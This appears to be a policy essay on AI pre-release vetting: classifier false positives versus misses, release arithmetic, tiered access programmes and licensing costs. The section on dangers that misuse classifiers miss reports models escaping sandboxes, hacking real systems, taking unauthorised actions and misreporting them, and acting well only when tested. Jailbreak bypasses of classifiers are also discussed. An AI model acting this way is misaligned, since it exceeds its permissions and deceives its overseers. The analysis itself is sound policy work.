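The fair test misses a fifth of the dangerous models, and four out of five of its holds are mistaken. It makes 103 errors, against 30 for releasing everything, but still cuts the cost by more than two thirds. The poor test barely improves on holding everything. If it caught only 40% of dangerous models, following it would be worse than holding every model. So a rough test can easily be worth having, but not if it is too rough. For most AI tests, nobody has measured the two rates needed to tell whether they are accurate enough to be useful.

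Carpenter and Ezell don't treat their objections as final either. When American drug law began in 1906, the government had no power to block most drugs before sale, and the FDA's methods developed over decades alongside pharmacology and statistics. For many new drugs the FDA now accepts stand-ins such as tumour shrinkage instead of waiting to count deaths, and AI testers may find similar stand-ins for catastrophe. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the argument, Carpenter (2024) suggests that governments could try out parts of an approval system without committing to a whole FDA, partly because AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. As Carpenter and Ezell admit, the weakness of this approach is that a society may not get the chance to learn from the worst outcomes.

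A vetting body would also learn slowly from releases that go well. If officials recorded their estimate of p, the risk of disaster, before every release, they could in principle check their estimates against the outcomes. But by the same arithmetic as for failed attacks, it takes about 150 releases without a disaster to show that the average risk is below 2%. At ten models a year that would take 15 years, and the last models would have little in common with the first. Near misses are much more frequent than disasters, so a vetting body that collected reports of them could learn sooner which of its tests had given any warning.

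## Would fewer false positives make approval routine?

Fewer false positives would probably make approval easier to get, but would not by themselves make it routine. Approval is routine when an examiner checks each model against a standard fixed in advance, so a developer can predict the result. Better classifiers would help developers meet such a standard, but officials would still have to write and publish it, and it would cover only the dangers that classifiers can reduce.

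The argument for a stronger link has four steps:

1. Officials decide whether to approve a model largely by looking at its safeguards.
2. Strict safeguards are costly for legitimate users, mainly because of false positives.
3. This cost is why developers and officials bargain over each model separately.
4. If strict safeguards became cheap, there would be little left to bargain about, and approval could become a check against a fixed standard.

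### Does approval depend on safeguards?

The return of Fable 5 is the best evidence that it does. Officials restricted the model over a bypass and lifted the restrictions once Anthropic had trained a classifier to block it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* called the result "US-approved safeguards". *Fable is Back*, by Alberto, quotes Anthropic's promise to give officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with "the safeguards that accompany them". An examiner with access to both a model and its safeguards can judge the product that the public will use.

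Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to work in a similar way. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license. He also wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Under such a law, a model with a dangerous ability could still reach the market if the developer's safeguards had kept pace.

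GPT-5.6 fits this pattern less well. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration wanted to approve access customer by customer. Officials can do that without looking at a classifier, because they are judging the customers. The benchmark in the June order also ranks models by what they can do, and CAISI often tests them with safeguards reduced. Safeguards clearly mattered in one American case, but it is too early to call them the general basis for approval.

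### What do developers and officials bargain about?

Strict safeguards almost certainly impose a heavy burden, and false positives are only part of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI introduced monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20% after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Even a safeguard that never blocked a harmless request could be expensive to run.

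It is much less clear that the burden on users drives the bargaining. It played some part in June, since Anthropic would have had less reason to resist if it could have blocked Amazon's technique without hindering honest programmers. But Anthropic and the officials argued mostly about how serious the bypass was, how much officials had told the company and how long it had to respond. The known negotiations over GPT-5.6 were about which customers could have the model first.

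Alberto suggests that developers might not fight hard over false positives because users can complain or leave, but the government can shut a company down. He therefore expects compromises that "keep the government happy and users scratching their heads". Anthropic accepted more false positives within three weeks. If he is right, false positives mostly result from the bargaining rather than cause it.

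Anthropic has since reported large cuts in blocked requests, in August, September and November. If the burden on users had been the main obstacle to routine approval, the American review should have become more predictable over those months. Instead, the government did not publish its framework, and the Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing a licence on Fable 5. This is only weak evidence, because the period was short and the cuts barely affected professional biologists and security testers.

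China's experience also suggests that approval can become routine without a low false-positive rate. Its regulator lets models refuse up to 5% of harmless questions, which is lenient, but Chinese developers, unlike American ones, know the pass mark before they apply. A published pass mark therefore seems to matter more for routine approval than a low false-positive rate does, although fewer false positives would make it easier to agree on a pass mark.

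### When do safeguards justify a release?

Without safeguards, officials should hold a model back when the expected harm, p × L, exceeds the benefit lost by waiting, D. Safeguards reduce the harm but add a cost of their own. Let m be the share of the harm that still gets through, and F the cost of the false positives, measured in the same unit and over the same period as D. Officials should then allow the release when

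F + p × m × L < D.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous (p = 0.1), L is 1,000 and D is 20. Releasing it without safeguards would cause an expected loss of 100, five times the loss from waiting. With safeguards, the decision depends on m and F.

| Share of harm that gets through (m) | Expected harm (p × m × L) | Release if F is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 15 |
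| 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 20 | No value is low enough |

When safeguards leave 20% of the harm (m = 0.2), the remaining harm equals the benefit of release, so release wouldn't be justified even if the classifier had no false positives. False positives affect the decision only if the safeguards stop more than 80% of the harm.

F also can hardly be larger than D, because when a classifier sends a blocked request to an older model, the user gets roughly what they would have got if officials had held the new model back. If false positives take away a tenth of the new model's benefit, F is 2.

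Cutting false positives may therefore do little to make approval more likely. Fable 5's classifiers interrupted at most 5% of sessions at launch. If every session is worth the same, F is at most 1 in this example, and officials should allow the release when m is below 0.19. Removing every false positive would raise that limit only to 0.20. The effect is larger if the blocked work is unusually valuable. If biologists and security staff would get 40% of the model's benefit but can't use the model for their work, F is 8 and the limit falls to 0.12.

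A developer can gain more by using a better classifier to reduce misses. If a model has F at 1 and m at 0.25, the total is 26 and officials should hold it back. Eliminating the false positives would lower the total only to 25, which is still too high. But if the developer keeps F at 1 and uses the better classifier to lower m to 0.15, the total falls to 16 and officials should allow the release. The classifier would block users as often as before, even though its improvement made the release acceptable.

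The next model may need an even better classifier. If p × L doubles because the model is more dangerous, the highest acceptable m falls from 0.2 to 0.1, even with no false positives. A more capable model may also bring more benefit, and if D doubles too, the limit stays at 0.2. If D grows by less, a classifier that was good enough for one model can be inadequate for its successor, even if it performs just as well as before.

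### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Anthropic seems to have run into this problem in the autumn of 2026. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described several delays that the company had accepted for safety. For example, it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

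Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, and some news reports treated it and the release pause as the same thing. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the training delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). The classifiers were the reason only for the release pause, which is due to end when they improve rather than on a set date.

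When Amodei explained the pause, he did not say whether the classifiers missed too many harmful requests or blocked too many harmless ones, and he gave no figures for the standard. Missed attacks seem the more likely problem, because he linked the standard to more capable models, and a successful attack does more harm with those. But false positives could also explain the pause, since Anthropic might have been able to catch enough attacks only by blocking so many harmless requests that the product was no longer worth launching.

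In June, Anthropic also lacked a precise enough biology classifier for Fable 5, but it launched the model anyway by blocking nearly all of biology. In the autumn, it held its models back instead. Under the rule, either m had become too high for any amount of blocking to fix, or a second very broad launch would have made F too high.

Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the new classifiers' rates of missed attacks and false positives when it releases the models. If the classifiers catch more attacks than those on Fable 5.2 but block about as many harmless requests, missed attacks probably delayed the models. If they catch about as many attacks but block fewer harmless requests, false positives probably caused the delay.

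Either way, the pause shows that a model's release can depend on its classifiers, at least when the developer makes the decision. It also shows that progress on false positives doesn't automatically carry over to the next model. In the same month, Anthropic reported about 55% fewer blocks on Fable 5.2, with no loss of robustness, but it evidently set a higher standard for later models.

### A sketch of a routine standard

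A regulator could turn a private standard like Anthropic's into a public one by setting limits on false positives, false negatives, and how long a known bypass may go unfixed. The limits in this table are illustrative.

| Requirement | Illustrative level | How an examiner could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum detection rate under expert attack | 95% of attack attempts in each area of danger | Hired experts and automated attackers spend a fixed number of hours on the finished product |
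| Maximum false-positive rate for each profession | 1% | The examiner submits a new sample of harmless requests typical of that profession |
| Deadline for fixing bypasses | Two days if critical, three weeks if serious, the next update if minor | The examiner repeats the attack, then resubmits the harmless sample |

A developer that met all three levels would get approval for misuse risks without further negotiation. The regulator would set the levels in advance for each class of capability, with stricter levels for more dangerous models.

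**Detection.** Anthropic's own policy already includes something like the first requirement. In 2025, the company assessed its safeguards against its ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which has seven criteria and requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's abilities with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote this standard and judged whether it had met it, whereas under licensing an outside examiner would judge.

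Testing every new model with expert attackers would be slow, but automation may help. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the company's goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The company compared the system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and in October it declared the goal met. An examiner could run a similar system against every release, but should not rely on the developer's own version, because the developer may have trained its classifiers against it.

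A standard would have to set a detection rate at a given false-positive rate. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, reports its results this way. The researchers had Fable 5 assess the safety of each conversation after answering. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both systems missed. A licensing test would need attacks people had written for the purpose, so that the examiner knew which requests were harmful.

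The examiner would also have to check that the safeguards were switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. An examiner who tested only the public product would have learned nothing about those exchanges, even if the detection rate was excellent.

Testing the false-positive limit for each profession requires a fairly large sample. If an examiner submits 1,000 harmless requests and wants 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is below 1%, the classifier may block no more than 4 of them. A classifier with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail that test more than half the time. With 5,000 requests and a maximum of 38 blocks, the same classifier would pass over 99% of the time. Small samples would make approval depend heavily on chance, and developers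 would probably dispute the results.

The examiner also has to know when a request has been blocked. Fable 5 launched with safeguards that silently weakened its help with some work on building frontier AI. After a backlash, Anthropic said it would make these interventions visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. A standard should require visible interventions from the start and count every harmless request that the classifier blocks, including those the developer meant to block.

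Classifiers may be unable to meet both limits for some professions. A penetration tester and a criminal can send identical requests, so a classifier that reads only the text can't catch 95% of the criminals' requests while blocking only 1% of the testers'. The regulator would have to allow more false positives for those professions or let developers use information about who is asking. If it ignored the problem, the bargaining would continue over exemptions.

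**Deadlines.** The longer a bypass stays open, the higher m is. Suppose a classifier normally lets 5% of the harm through, and once a year someone finds a universal jailbreak that lets all of it through. If the developer closes the jailbreak in 18 days, about as long as the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted, m averages about 0.10 over the year. If closing it takes 90 days, m averages about 0.28, and officials in the earlier example should not have allowed the release. Averaging over the year is reasonable for something like fraud, which goes on all year, but it is too lenient for a biological weapon, because an attacker might get all the help they need in a few days. A bypass that gives such help may justify switching off the affected abilities until the developer has fixed it.

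Resubmitting the harmless sample after each repair would stop developers from fixing every bypass by blocking more. Under this standard, Anthropic would have had to show in June that the classifier it trained against Amazon's technique kept the false-positive rate for programmers below the limit.

### Would officials just demand stricter thresholds?

Officials could respond to every improvement in classifiers by demanding that fewer harmful requests get through, which would leave users with just as many false positives. They might do this because the public blames officials much more for an attack than for a biologist's blocked question. Developers would then have less reason to improve their classifiers, because each improvement would only bring a stricter demand.

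Some of this strictness would be justified. Suppose F is 8 and m is 0.1, so with the earlier figures the total cost is 18. A better classifier could lower F to 2 and the total to 12. Officials could instead leave F at 8 and have the developer lower m to 0.05, for a total of 13, which is nearly as good. They would go too far if they then raised F from 8 to 12 to lower m from 0.05 to 0.04, because that would prevent 1 unit of expected harm but add 4 units of cost for legitimate users.

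A published limit on false positives would help prevent this. Officials could still raise the limit, but they would have to do it openly, and the affected professions could object. So far, Anthropic has passed much of its progress on to ordinary users, and no official is known to have objected, perhaps because the American government has never set a level for either error.

### Could developers pass the test without improving the product?

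A developer that knew the sample could train its classifier to allow those questions while still blocking similar ones from real users. The developer could also learn to stop the examiner's usual attacks and neglect others. The usual remedy is to publish a description of the sample, keep the questions secret and write new ones for each test. Examiners could also ask professionals to grade a random selection of requests the classifier had blocked in real use. If the product blocked far more harmless requests than expected from the test, the developer would have to explain the difference.

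Liability would give developers another reason to look beyond the test. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees but adds that liability is not enough on its own. Under Amodei's rule, a developer could pass the official test and still owe damages for an attack it should have prevented. However, lawsuits mainly punish misses. A researcher whose harmless question went to a weaker model would rarely have a case worth bringing, so liability could push developers towards more false positives.

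Neither remedy would eliminate jailbreaks, but the rule doesn't require that. In the example, officials should allow a release if F is below 10, even though a tenth of the harm still gets through. But they would have to accept in advance that a lawful product will sometimes have a known bypass, which is hard to reconcile with what they demanded of Anthropic in June and would be even harder to accept after a real attack.

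### Dangers that misuse classifiers don't address

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The problem was the model's own behaviour. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope it was given and how it reported its actions. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the unauthorised behaviour.

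A classifier that looks for misuse can do little about harm a model causes without being misused, because the user may have asked for something harmless. For example, someone might ask a model to tidy up a database, and the model might delete records it had no permission to touch and leave the deletion out of its report. The rule therefore needs another term, H, for the expected harm from the model's actions when nobody misuses it. Officials should allow the release when F + p × m × L + H is less than D. In the example, if F is 5 and m is 0.1, they should hold the model once H reaches 5. If H is 20 or more, even a perfect misuse classifier with no false positives would not justify the release.

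Regulators could set fixed tests for this kind of behaviour too. A rule that a new model must do no worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's two evaluations would be fairly simple to apply. Developers can also run monitors that stop unauthorised actions as they happen. These produce false positives when they interrupt legitimate work, so better sorting would help with monitors too. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so passing one of these tests would be weaker evidence than passing a misuse test, where the examiner plays the attacker.

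Some harm also happens before anyone applies for approval. The Hugging Face break-in took place during a cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI's agents. According to Johnson, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments over the summer, and some hacked into real-world systems while trying to carry out an objective. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also reports early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

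Anthropic had similar trouble and paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

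A check at release would have come too late for both companies, however accurate their classifiers were. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from known kinds of misaligned behaviour as less likely when customers use its models than when the company uses them internally. To reduce the risk from internal use, a regulator would need rules for training and internal use. OpenAI already divides its precautions by stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them to customers. A routine standard for false positives and misses would fit the release stage, but OpenAI's summer emergency began in the research stage.

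## Who gets access under a vetting regime, and what do delays and blocks cost?

In 2026, large technology firms and operators of critical infrastructure usually got the most capable models first. Verified professionals got them later, and the public got them last, with the strictest safeguards. The average user probably loses more from a 30-day review than from a year of false positives at the rates Anthropic has reported. Biologists and penetration testers lose more from false positives, because a classifier can block most of their work for as long as the model is on sale.

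### How release in tiers works

Staged release predates the current disputes. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in successive versions so that people could assess each one before the next came out. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the latest schemes as a consolidation of that practice.

Access tiers now differ in their safeguards as well as their timing. A developer that knows who is using a model can drop some of the classifiers it needs for unknown users. In 2025, Anthropic exempted some customers from its weapons classifiers after checking by hand that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. The split between Fable and Mythos applies the same idea to a whole product line, and only vetted security staff and life scientists can use Mythos 5.2.

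Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not plan to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

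In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. SecurityWeek later reported that Anthropic was expanding the project alongside US government partners and focusing on critical infrastructure organisations with strict security controls.

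**Verified security professionals.** Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, which replaced a single level in October. All three include Mythos models, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What Anthropic checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business registration, the applicant's work, account security | Two days |
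| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Evidence of offensive security work, background checks, controlled devices | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and why Red Team Access is not enough | None |

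An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a professional accreditation or was recently credited publicly for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

Approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on the applicant's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients must apply again for each service, and its clients may not prompt the model themselves.

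OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. On April 30 it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a personal newsletter. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says the leading developers are converging on selective access because it lets them sell their most capable cyber models while controlling them. But RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have or how freely they can test a model.

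Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. The cyber programme is separate, so a company that does both kinds of work needs both approvals. Pricing depends on a third check. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers a team plan to laboratory heads at universities and nonprofit institutes. A biologist at a start-up is not eligible for that plan, but any researcher can apply for credits.

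**Customers the government approves.** The government helped choose the first tier of customers for GPT-5.6. A security firm that wants Red Team Access can read the criteria and collect the evidence, but officials published no such criteria for GPT-5.6. RUSI makes a similar complaint about the June order, whose term "trusted partner" doesn't specify what a partner may do with a model. RUSI says such terms are political designations used in place of technical ones.

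### Delay and blocking in the same unit

A delay keeps everyone on the older model for a while. Blocking sends some requests to the older model, and exclusion keeps some people from using the new model at all. One way to compare delay with blocking is to count user-days, each being one day that one person goes without the new model's advantage.

Suppose a million people would use a new model every day for a year. A 30-day review would take away 30 million user-days of access. If the developer instead releases the model at once with a classifier that blocks 1% of sessions, each user loses 1% of 365 days, or 3.65 days, for a total of 3.65 million user-days.

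| Policy | Total user-days lost in the year | Loss for an ordinary user | Loss for a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review, then no blocks | 30 million | 30 | 30 |
| No review, 1% of everyone's sessions blocked | 3.65 million | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| No review, 5% of everyone's sessions blocked | 18.25 million | 18.25 | 18.25 |
| No review, all specialists' sessions and 0.5% of others' blocked | 16.4 million | 1.8 | 365 |

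The example assumes that every session has the same value, that every blocked session was harmless and lost all of the new model's advantage, and that no better model appears within the year. It leaves out any harm that the review or the classifier prevents. On these assumptions, blocking loses as much value as the review when the classifier blocks 30/365 of sessions, or about 8.2%. Fable 5's rate at launch was below 5%.

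The last row assumes that 4% of users are biologists and security staff. They lose 365 user-days each, so even an eleven-month review would leave them better off if it ended with a classifier that let them work. Everyone else loses less than two days and would much prefer the immediate release. Comparing averages can't settle this disagreement, because each option helps one group and hurts the other.

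Review delays add up when developers release models more often. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, each an equal improvement on the last, and each waits 30 days for review. Each user would lose access to the newest model for 120 days a year. If 5% of sessions were blocked all year instead, and blocked requests went to the previous model, each user would still lose the equivalent of about 18 days.

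The same arithmetic supports Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 in June with nearly all of biology blocked. The company improved the classifier 59 days later. If it had waited until then to launch, every user would have lost 59 days of access. Ignoring the suspension, the average user lost the equivalent of about 3 days over the same period because 5% of sessions were blocked. Professional biologists gained almost nothing from the early launch, but waiting would not have helped them, because the August update still blocked their work.

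A block costs less when the older model is nearly as good. The results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest how much this varies by profession:

- On a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%.
- On a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, the scores were 89.6% and 81.3%.

Based on these tests, a security tester would lose more than a protein designer by falling back to Opus. But Anthropic ran Opus without safeguards, and the version ordinary customers use may also refuse the request. The user would then lose the older model's help as well, and counting user-days would understate the loss.

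Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a broader test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards, so the average loss across science may be very small.

### Who has paid so far

The evidence consists mainly of individual complaints and one lawsuit, so it shows which groups were affected but not how many people.

Security staff could often get a block lifted if they could prove who they were. The researcher behind AppSec Santa was blocked one morning and approved that afternoon, though this was one person's experience with an early, much simpler version of the verification programme. Access to the best model took longer. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the programme as covering only Opus and Sonnet, with Mythos to follow. Individual researchers could apply for Mythos through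 the programme from October, six months after Apple and Microsoft got access. Open-source maintainers had a separate route from the start.

Biologists had a harder time, and at first so did people with only a passing interest in biology. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* reports that Fable 5 refused to discuss mitochondria. Maheshwary, speaking for Anthropic, defended the tradeoff and said the company intended to offer Mythos-class models without these safeguards to the wider life sciences community. Until it does, professionals have to rely on the separate verification programme.

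The June suspension showed foreign customers that they could lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. They also waited longer than Americans for Mythos 5. When Fable 5 returned to the public, DIGIT reported that Mythos 5 had gone back only to a group of US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access for international partners. A foreign power company in Glasswing could therefore be without the model while an American one was using it.

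HSF Kramer reports that Legion, a legal technology company with offices in Canada, is challenging the government's order in court and says the loss of access for its Canadian teams significantly affected its business. Besides losing the new model's advantage over the old one, a company like this may have to rewrite and retest any product it has built on the model before it can switch. Few companies can have come to depend on Fable 5 in its three days on sale, so the same order would probably do far more damage if the model had been on sale for a year.

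### The head start for defenders

The best argument for tiered access is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers get the tool that finds them. By the time Anthropic announced Glasswing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Developers had fixed both before Anthropic described them.

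Fable 5 reached the public 63 days after Glasswing began. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as defenders. Much of the benefit of early access also reaches people outside the first tier, because a fix to Linux protects everyone who installs it. This is a good reason to give early access to maintainers of widely used software. The argument is weaker for a bank that uses the model only on its own systems, since its competitors and their customers gain little.

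A head start also helps only with flaws that are fixed before it ends. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the bottleneck in security is now verifying, disclosing and patching the large number of vulnerabilities that Mythos-class models find. If patching takes longer than the head start, many of the flaws will still be open when the public gets the model, and a longer delay would do more harm to other users. RUSI also worries that attention to the most capable models will distract organisations from basic protections, such as secure logins and resistance to phishing.

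Tiers also reduce false positives for people with good reasons to make risky-looking requests, because verified and public users don't have to share one threshold. A verified tester can write an exploit for a client's system, subject to the client-work rules, while the public classifier still blocks the same request from unverified users.

### Favouritism, privacy and exclusion

Whoever chooses which users get access first can use that power to reward friends. Conner, of the Center for American Progress, imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. Nothing like this is known to have happened, but the public could not easily detect it under rules that officials keep secret.

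Companies can also favour some applicants over others. Amazon Web Services, whose parent company invests in Anthropic, was one of Glasswing's launch partners. It also runs a large share of the world's computing infrastructure, so Anthropic had a good reason to include it regardless of the investment. Published criteria make such choices easier to judge, and Anthropic now has them for its cyber programme. The company can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and a rejected applicant can only reapply to the same company. RUSI wants shared criteria across the industry and some form of recourse for people who are denied access.

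**Privacy.** An individual who applies for Defense Access may have to supply a government identity document and a live selfie. By default, Anthropic keeps what people send to Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. For the cyber programme, it also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Keeping these records creates a risk for security teams, because their prompts may describe unpatched flaws in their own systems, which a thief could use to break in. Some organisations can use the programme without data retention, and Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible customers store the records themselves.

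After the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that this was meant to help it comply. With such data, the company could obey a similar order without shutting out Americans. The next order might therefore cause less disruption and meet less opposition in the United States, but foreign customers would be no better off.

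**Independent researchers.** An individual can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover exploit development. A skilled researcher who works alone therefore can't get the permissions available to a company with two certified testers, however good the researcher's record. Anthropic has some reason for this rule, since a company is easier to hold to account and can supervise its staff, but it makes access depend more on belonging to an organisation than on being trustworthy.

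RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and that evaluators will need deeper access as models become more sophisticated. If developers give too little, vetting bodies will have less independent evidence about jailbreaks and will make worse decisions.

RUSI argues that American control of access encourages other governments to build their own models or use open-weight ones. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, and Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Poorer countries are less able to pay for such alternatives. The listed price of Mythos fell from $25 per million input tokens for the preview to $8 for version 5.2, but applicants still need paid accounts and, for the higher tiers, documents that small organisations may not have. If excluded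 applicants turn to open-weight models, they will be using models without enforceable safeguards.

They may also doubt that the first tier is purely defensive. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* relays press reports that Anthropic had engineers at the NSA to help the agency use Mythos in operations against China and Iran. If those reports are right, early access can give American intelligence a head start in attacking as well as defending.

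### Can verification replace better classifiers?

Verification can remove false positives that no classifier could remove by reading the request alone. In the earlier example of a service with about 5,000 mistaken blocks a day, suppose 2,000 of them are professionals' requests that read exactly like 20 harmful ones. If the developer verifies the people behind 1,500 of the professional requests and wrongly verifies the sender of one harmful request, it prevents 1,500 mistaken blocks and lets through one harmful request. Allowing all the identical requests without verification would let through all 20 harmful ones.

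That leaves 3,500 mistaken blocks, of which 500 affect professionals who haven't applied or didn't qualify and 3,000 affect people like pupils and patients. People in the second group won't submit a business registration to ask a basic biology question, and Anthropic's cyber programme isn't available on its free plan anyway, so only a better classifier will help them.

Verified users still need good classifiers. Anthropic warns that they may run into blocks on work their tier allows, and it prohibits activities such as extortion and physical damage at every level. Even under Red Team Access, a classifier can't check whether a client has consented to a test. Anthropic requires applicants to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but it mostly has to trust them to get that approval.

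Verification also makes approved accounts a target for theft, because whoever steals one gets its looser safeguards. Anthropic therefore requires protections such as frequently replaced access keys, and from December 15 it will require phishing-resistant logins even for Defense Access. Each requirement helps prevent misuse but also makes it harder for a volunteer or a small charity to qualify.

Tiers could make the public classifier look better without improving it. When professionals move to Mythos, their blocked requests disappear from Fable's traffic, and its reported false positive rate falls. The developer may then feel less pressure to improve the classifier, because the users who complained most have left. An examiner could check for this by running each new version of the classifier on a fixed set of harmless requests that includes the professionals' questions.

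## Would licensing protect the largest developers from competition?

Licensing would probably protect the largest closed developers from smaller closed ones, even if officials treated every applicant fairly. It would protect them much less from open-weight models, which the American review does not cover. Those models are only months behind the best closed models, at least at hacking.

### The cost of an application

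Lyons argues that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the costs of pre-release compliance much more easily than start-ups. This matters only if most of the cost is fixed, so that a small company pays about as much as a large one. That seems likely for testing, since expert attackers need about as many hours to test a model with a thousand users as one with a billion. If an application cost $20 million, it would add 1% to the budget of a developer that spends $2 billion on a model, and 40% to the budget of one that spends $50 million.

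These figures are illustrative. Lyons gives none, and nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what frontier developers spend to comply with California's S.B. 53 or the EU's AI Act. California requires a safety framework only from developers with large revenues, for whom the cost of writing one is probably trivial. A licence would cost more, because the developer would also have to produce test results that satisfy an examiner.

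The best numbers come from medical devices. The FDA puts each type of device in one of three classes. Makers of the riskiest devices, in Class III, must run clinical trials, and approval costs them $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices must show that their device resembles one already on sale, and this costs them about $24 million. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types it had not moved.

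After medical devices were moved from Class III to Class II, ten times as many firms with no approved device entered the market, as did four times as many firms that already sold another approved device. Patent filings tripled, with especially large increases among small and inexperienced firms. Prices of the medical procedures that use these devices fell by 40%. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not rise significantly.

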